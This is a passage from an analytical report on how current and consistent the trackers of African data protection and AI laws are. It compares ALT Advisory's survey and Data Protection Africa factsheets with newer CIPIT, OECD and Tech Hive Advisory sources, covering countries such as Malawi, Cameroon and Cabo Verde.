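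The larger number of laws cannot fully explain the IAPP figure. The IAPP count leaves only four laws without the right, whereas Data Protection Africa has eight, or six after the corrections above. At least two countries must therefore have changed their laws between the counts or been classified differently. Malawi, for example, passed a new law in 2024.

Different definitions probably account for some of the rest. Data Protection Africa counts protection against legal decisions that evaluate someone's personality and against decisions with other legal effects that rest solely on automated profiling. Tsebee and Oloyede describe a broader right, against automated decisions that could significantly affect a person. The 2022 survey may have been broader still, since Power Singh Inc. summarised its 30 countries as those whose laws address automated decision-making "in some way".

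The title of Data Protection Africa's analysis refers to regulating AI, but its count covers laws on automated decisions, which are not necessarily laws on AI. Hennemann, in *African data protection laws and artificial intelligence*, uses "AI" only for algorithms that adapt as they process data. By that definition, a bank that refuses loans with a fixed formula makes automated decisions without using AI. Hennemann found no AI-specific data protection rules in any African country as of 2020, but noted that general data protection laws apply whenever an AI system processes personal data. The number of African data protection laws that regulate AI could therefore be none, about 25 or all of them, depending on what "regulate AI" means.

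## How current the records are and who uses them

A count can also be wrong because a law has changed since someone coded it. The AI survey stops at June 2022, but Data Protection Africa is harder to date because ALT Advisory revises the factsheets one at a time.

When the site opened in 2019, ALT Advisory promised to update it as countries passed or amended laws and set up authorities. Data Protection Africa again promised "continual updates" when it released the dataset. In the site's legal notice, however, it warns of possible "delays, omissions or inaccuracies" and advises readers to consult an ALT Advisory professional before acting on the information.

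### How old the factsheets are

The factsheets normally end with the date of their last update. The table below gives that date for six countries, and the month in which each factsheet showed it, because ALT Advisory may have revised some of them since.

| Country | Last update | As it stood in | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 23 May 2022 | September 2025 | The Data Protection Act of 2024 |
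| Ethiopia | 24 May 2022 | November 2025 | A data protection law passed after January 2024 |
| Cabo Verde | 25 May 2022 | September 2024 | The 2021 amendment of its law |
| Cameroon | 26 May 2022 | November 2025 | The data protection law of December 2024 |
| Tanzania | 15 May 2023 | September 2024 | Any analysis of the 2022 Act |
| Nigeria | 14 June 2023 | April 2024 | No missing law |

The first four updates were on four consecutive days. The researchers probably went through the whole set in May 2022 and later revisited only the records of countries where they noticed a major new law.

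Some updates were very quick. Data Protection Africa revised the Nigerian factsheet on 14 June 2023, the day it says President Tinubu signed the new Act, though the factsheet still listed his predecessor, Muhammadu Buhari, as president. The Tanzanian update came two weeks after that country's Act took effect.

The update for Cameroon took much longer. The country's data protection law dates from December 2024, but in November 2025 Data Protection Africa's *Cameroon Data Protection Factsheet* still listed it as having no such law. Data Protection Africa had added the law by July 2026, so the update came 11 to 19 months after the law. The researchers had not rewritten the list of people's rights, which still came from older rules on subjects such as telecommunications and banking. But the change shows that ALT Advisory was working on the site at some point after November 2025.

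Old entries also affect counts unevenly. In May 2022 Malawi, Ethiopia and Cameroon all lacked a general data protection law, but the answer to the question on automated decisions is "no" for Malawi, "no law" for Cameroon and "unknown" for Ethiopia. Data Protection Africa's *Ethiopia Data Protection Factsheet* explains that Ethiopia's answer is "unknown" because its draft law existed only in Amharic. A researcher who counted only the "no" answers would miss Ethiopia and Cameroon.

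### Malawi's factsheet and its 2024 Act

President Lazarus Chakwera signed Malawi's *Data Protection Act* (2024) on 31 January 2024. It came into force on 3 June 2024, according to *Malawi's Data Protection Act* by Tsebee, Owoyemi and Adaramola. Fifteen months later, Data Protection Africa still listed Malawi as having no data protection law and based its answers about the country on a 2016 statute on electronic transactions.

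| Question | Factsheet | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a data protection authority? | Unclear | Yes, the communications regulator (section 4) |
| Must organisations report a data breach to the authority? | No | Yes, within 72 hours (section 36) |
| Must they tell the people affected? | No | Yes, if the risk to them is high (section 37) |
| Does the law apply to foreign organisations? | No | Yes, if they offer goods or services to people in Malawi or monitor them there (section 3) |
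| Does it restrict transfers of data abroad? | No | Yes (section 38) |
| Can people request deletion? | Yes | Yes (section 22) |
| Is there a right concerning automated decisions? | No | Yes (section 25) |

Section 25 has the same contract exception as South Africa's POPIA, along with exceptions for consent and for decisions that another law authorises. An organisation that relies on an exception must take "appropriate measures" to protect the person, but the Act does not specify these measures.

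Unlike POPIA, the Act requires an organisation to tell people, when it collects their data, that it makes automated decisions (section 15). An organisation must also assess the risks of an automated system before using it and send the assessment to the authority, although the minister can grant exemptions (section 30). Section 26 also allows restrictions on people's rights for many purposes, including national security and economic interests.

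Some answers for Malawi would need judgement even with the new Act at hand. Section 4 requires the authority to work free of anyone's direction, but the authority is also the communications regulator. Data Protection Africa answered "no" on structural independence for a similar arrangement in Côte d'Ivoire, so it would probably answer the same way for Malawi.

Parts of the old factsheet are still useful, because the Act preserves the duties that organisations have under the 2016 statute, and people can request access, correction and deletion under both laws. But in 2025 the factsheet was wrong about whether Malawians can challenge an automated decision.

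### Cabo Verde's missing amendment

Data Protection Africa's factsheet on Cabo Verde cites only the laws of 2001 and 2013. It omits parliament's 2021 amendment to the 2001 law, although it was last updated a year after that amendment. Hogan Lovells' *Recent developments in African data protection laws* and Africa Arbitration's *Cape Verde makes significant changes to its data protection law* both mention the amendment.

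Africa Arbitration's short notice does not list the changes, but it gives parliament's reasons, which included the growth of profiling and AI and a wish to bring the law up to international standards. Two of the factsheet's answers therefore look doubtful: that organisations need not report data breaches, and that people cannot request deletion. The newer Malawian and Nigerian laws include both a duty to report breaches and a right to deletion. The factsheet's "yes" to a right concerning automated decisions is probably still correct, since a parliament concerned about profiling is unlikely to have removed it. All three answers need checking against the amended law.

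### Data protection laws since January 2024

ALT Advisory counted 36 African data protection laws in January 2024 (Data Protection Africa, *Mapping the progress (and delays) for data protection in Africa*). Two years earlier, the law firm Hogan Lovells had counted 33 countries with data protection laws or regulations.

The number of African countries with data protection laws then rose faster. *Enforcement of Data Protection Laws in Africa* (Raji, 2026) put it at about 44 in December 2025. Tech Hive Advisory, a technology policy consultancy, counted about 45 in its *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026), after Burundi's National Assembly adopted a law on 15 January 2026. CIPIT's count for April 2026 was 44.

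New laws in six countries account for most of the rise. Malawi, Ethiopia and Cameroon passed laws after ALT Advisory's count, and MyJoyOnline reports new laws in Djibouti in June 2025, The Gambia in September 2025 and Burundi in January 2026. These six bring the total to 42, two short of CIPIT's figure. Different definitions may account for the other two. For example, the Democratic Republic of the Congo regulates personal data through a general Digital Code, which researchers might not all count as a data protection law.

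CIPIT's summary also leaves three countries unaccounted for. It covers 54 countries but counts 44 with a law and seven without. The seven may instead be the countries that have a law but no working authority, because subtracting the 37 with a working authority from the 44 with a law also gives seven.

In January 2024 ALT Advisory knew of draft laws in Ethiopia, Malawi and Namibia and saw no progress in another 16 countries. Cameroon was not on its list of drafts but had a law 11 months later, so other countries with no recorded progress may also be closer to a law than they look. ALT Advisory found laws in 54% of East African countries, against 73% in Southern Africa. That comparison has probably changed as well, because Ethiopia, Djibouti and Burundi are all usually considered part of East Africa.

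A count of countries with data protection laws doesn't change when a country passes a new law or amends its old one. Botswana's new law took effect in January 2025, and Algeria amended its law in July 2025. Data protection authorities also change. In May 2023, Data Protection Africa noted that Tanzania had apparently not yet appointed the board of its data protection commission. Three years later, the commission was warning organisations to register or risk fines, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)*. Madagascar had no authority when ALT Advisory wrote its factsheet on the country, but it has since joined the network of African data protection authorities, so it presumably has one now.

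In Niger, by contrast, the government approved a decree to dissolve the data protection authority and give its work to two ministries. ALT Advisory's 2023 results could therefore understate how independent the authorities are in some countries and overstate it in others.

### AI strategies and AI laws since 2022

The survey's count of four national AI strategies is now far too low. In a 2026 case study, also called *AI governance in Africa*, the OECD lists 17 countries that had adopted a strategy by April 2026. (Zimbabwe appears twice, so the list has 18 entries.) The OECD includes Egypt and Mauritius from ALT Advisory's four but omits Morocco and Sierra Leone without giving a reason.

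The OECD is probably right about Sierra Leone, because Tech Hive Advisory reported in mid-2026 that the country was working with the World Bank on its first national AI strategy. ALT Advisory may have recorded a "yes" for a broader digital plan, in which case the 2022 total should have been three. There is no similar evidence against Morocco's strategy.

The OECD's list also has doubtful entries. It dates Algeria's strategy to 2024, but in 2026 Tech Hive Advisory described Algeria as still developing one. It lists Lesotho both among the countries that have adopted a strategy and among those still working on one. The total is 15 without these two countries, or 19 if they are kept and Morocco and Sierra Leone are added.

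The dates also depend on what counts as adoption. The OECD dates Ghana's strategy to 2023, but the country's president launched it on 24 March 2026, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)* (2026).

The survey's other main finding, that no African country had a dedicated AI law, may still be true. Kenya and Ethiopia had tabled drafts by June 2026, according to allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), and Morocco was drafting a law. Kenya's bill would create an AI commissioner, sort AI systems into four levels of risk and require developers to label AI-generated content. South Africa has not got as far. Its government withdrew the draft AI policy because it contained references that an AI system had invented, and appointed a panel to rewrite it. Members of parliament were still considering a separate AI Act in November 2026, when the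 officials redrafting the policy said they had no mandate to brief parliament, according to *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026). A country with less press coverage could already have passed an AI law.

Rules for single sectors have advanced further. In 2026 Mauritius's government approved regulations on AI in higher education, which let a public commission set binding standards and ban uses that facilitate bias or plagiarism. Mauritius would still get only a "partial" for AI law in the survey, because these rules apply only to higher education.

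In 2022, Tanzania had "no" in all six columns of the table. It now has a statutory right concerning automated decisions and is setting up an AI authority, as are Rwanda and Mozambique.

### Who uses the two resources

ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, republished the AI survey in 2024, which brought it more readers. The site listed the results in the present tense, which made old figures look current. The results included the mistaken total of 13 expert bodies and a count of four strategies that was already out of date.

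Chambers' *Navigating EA's Data Protection Framework*, a guide for investors in East Africa, may also draw on ALT Advisory's work. Its sentence about the number of African data protection laws more than doubling in a decade is identical to one in ALT Advisory's January 2024 analysis, but both could have used an earlier text.

Davis, a researcher at ALT Advisory, wrote the report for the Open Government Partnership, and Data Protection Africa drew on it, so the report is not an example of outside use.

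None of this is evidence that either resource has influenced a law or policy. Such evidence might be a parliamentary committee relying on the dataset or an official using a factsheet to draft a bill. Timing alone would not show influence. Malawi's right concerning automated decisions came into force after the survey appeared, but the government had already asked for comments on a data protection bill in 2021.

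### Which tracker to use for which question

Several newer resources now cover parts of the same ground.

| Resource | Coverage | Method | Most recent information | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT Advisory's AI survey | 55 countries | Six fixed questions, answered from public documents | June 2022 | The position in mid-2022 |
| Data Protection Africa | 55 countries | Coded answers and legal summaries | Varies by country | What a particular law contains |
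| CIPIT | 54 countries | Country profiles of laws and authorities | April 2026 | Whether a country has a law and a working authority |
| OECD | Countries with an AI strategy or work towards one | A list, with some information from a workshop of officials | April 2026 | Which governments have a strategy |
| Tech Hive Advisory | News from across Africa | A summary every two months | June 2026 | Recent bills, fines and appointments |

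CIPIT's dashboard is the better place to start when checking whether a law exists, since it is newer and has one date for all countries. Data Protection Africa gives more detail, such as how authorities raise money or whether people must justify a request for deletion. The OECD and Tech Hive Advisory are useful for updating the AI survey, but neither answers the survey's six questions for every country, so their information cannot simply replace its table.

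The non-profit behind the African AI Governance Index plans to cover 54 countries and to look at energy supply and skilled workers as well as regulation, according to Graphic Online's *New AI governance platform seeks to map Africa's digital future*. The index is therefore closer to the Oxford Insights index of government readiness than to ALT Advisory's survey of rules. The non-profit wants local partners to check the data in each country, which could uncover documents that a search of public sources would miss. At the launch, it was still looking for those partners, funders and advisory board members.
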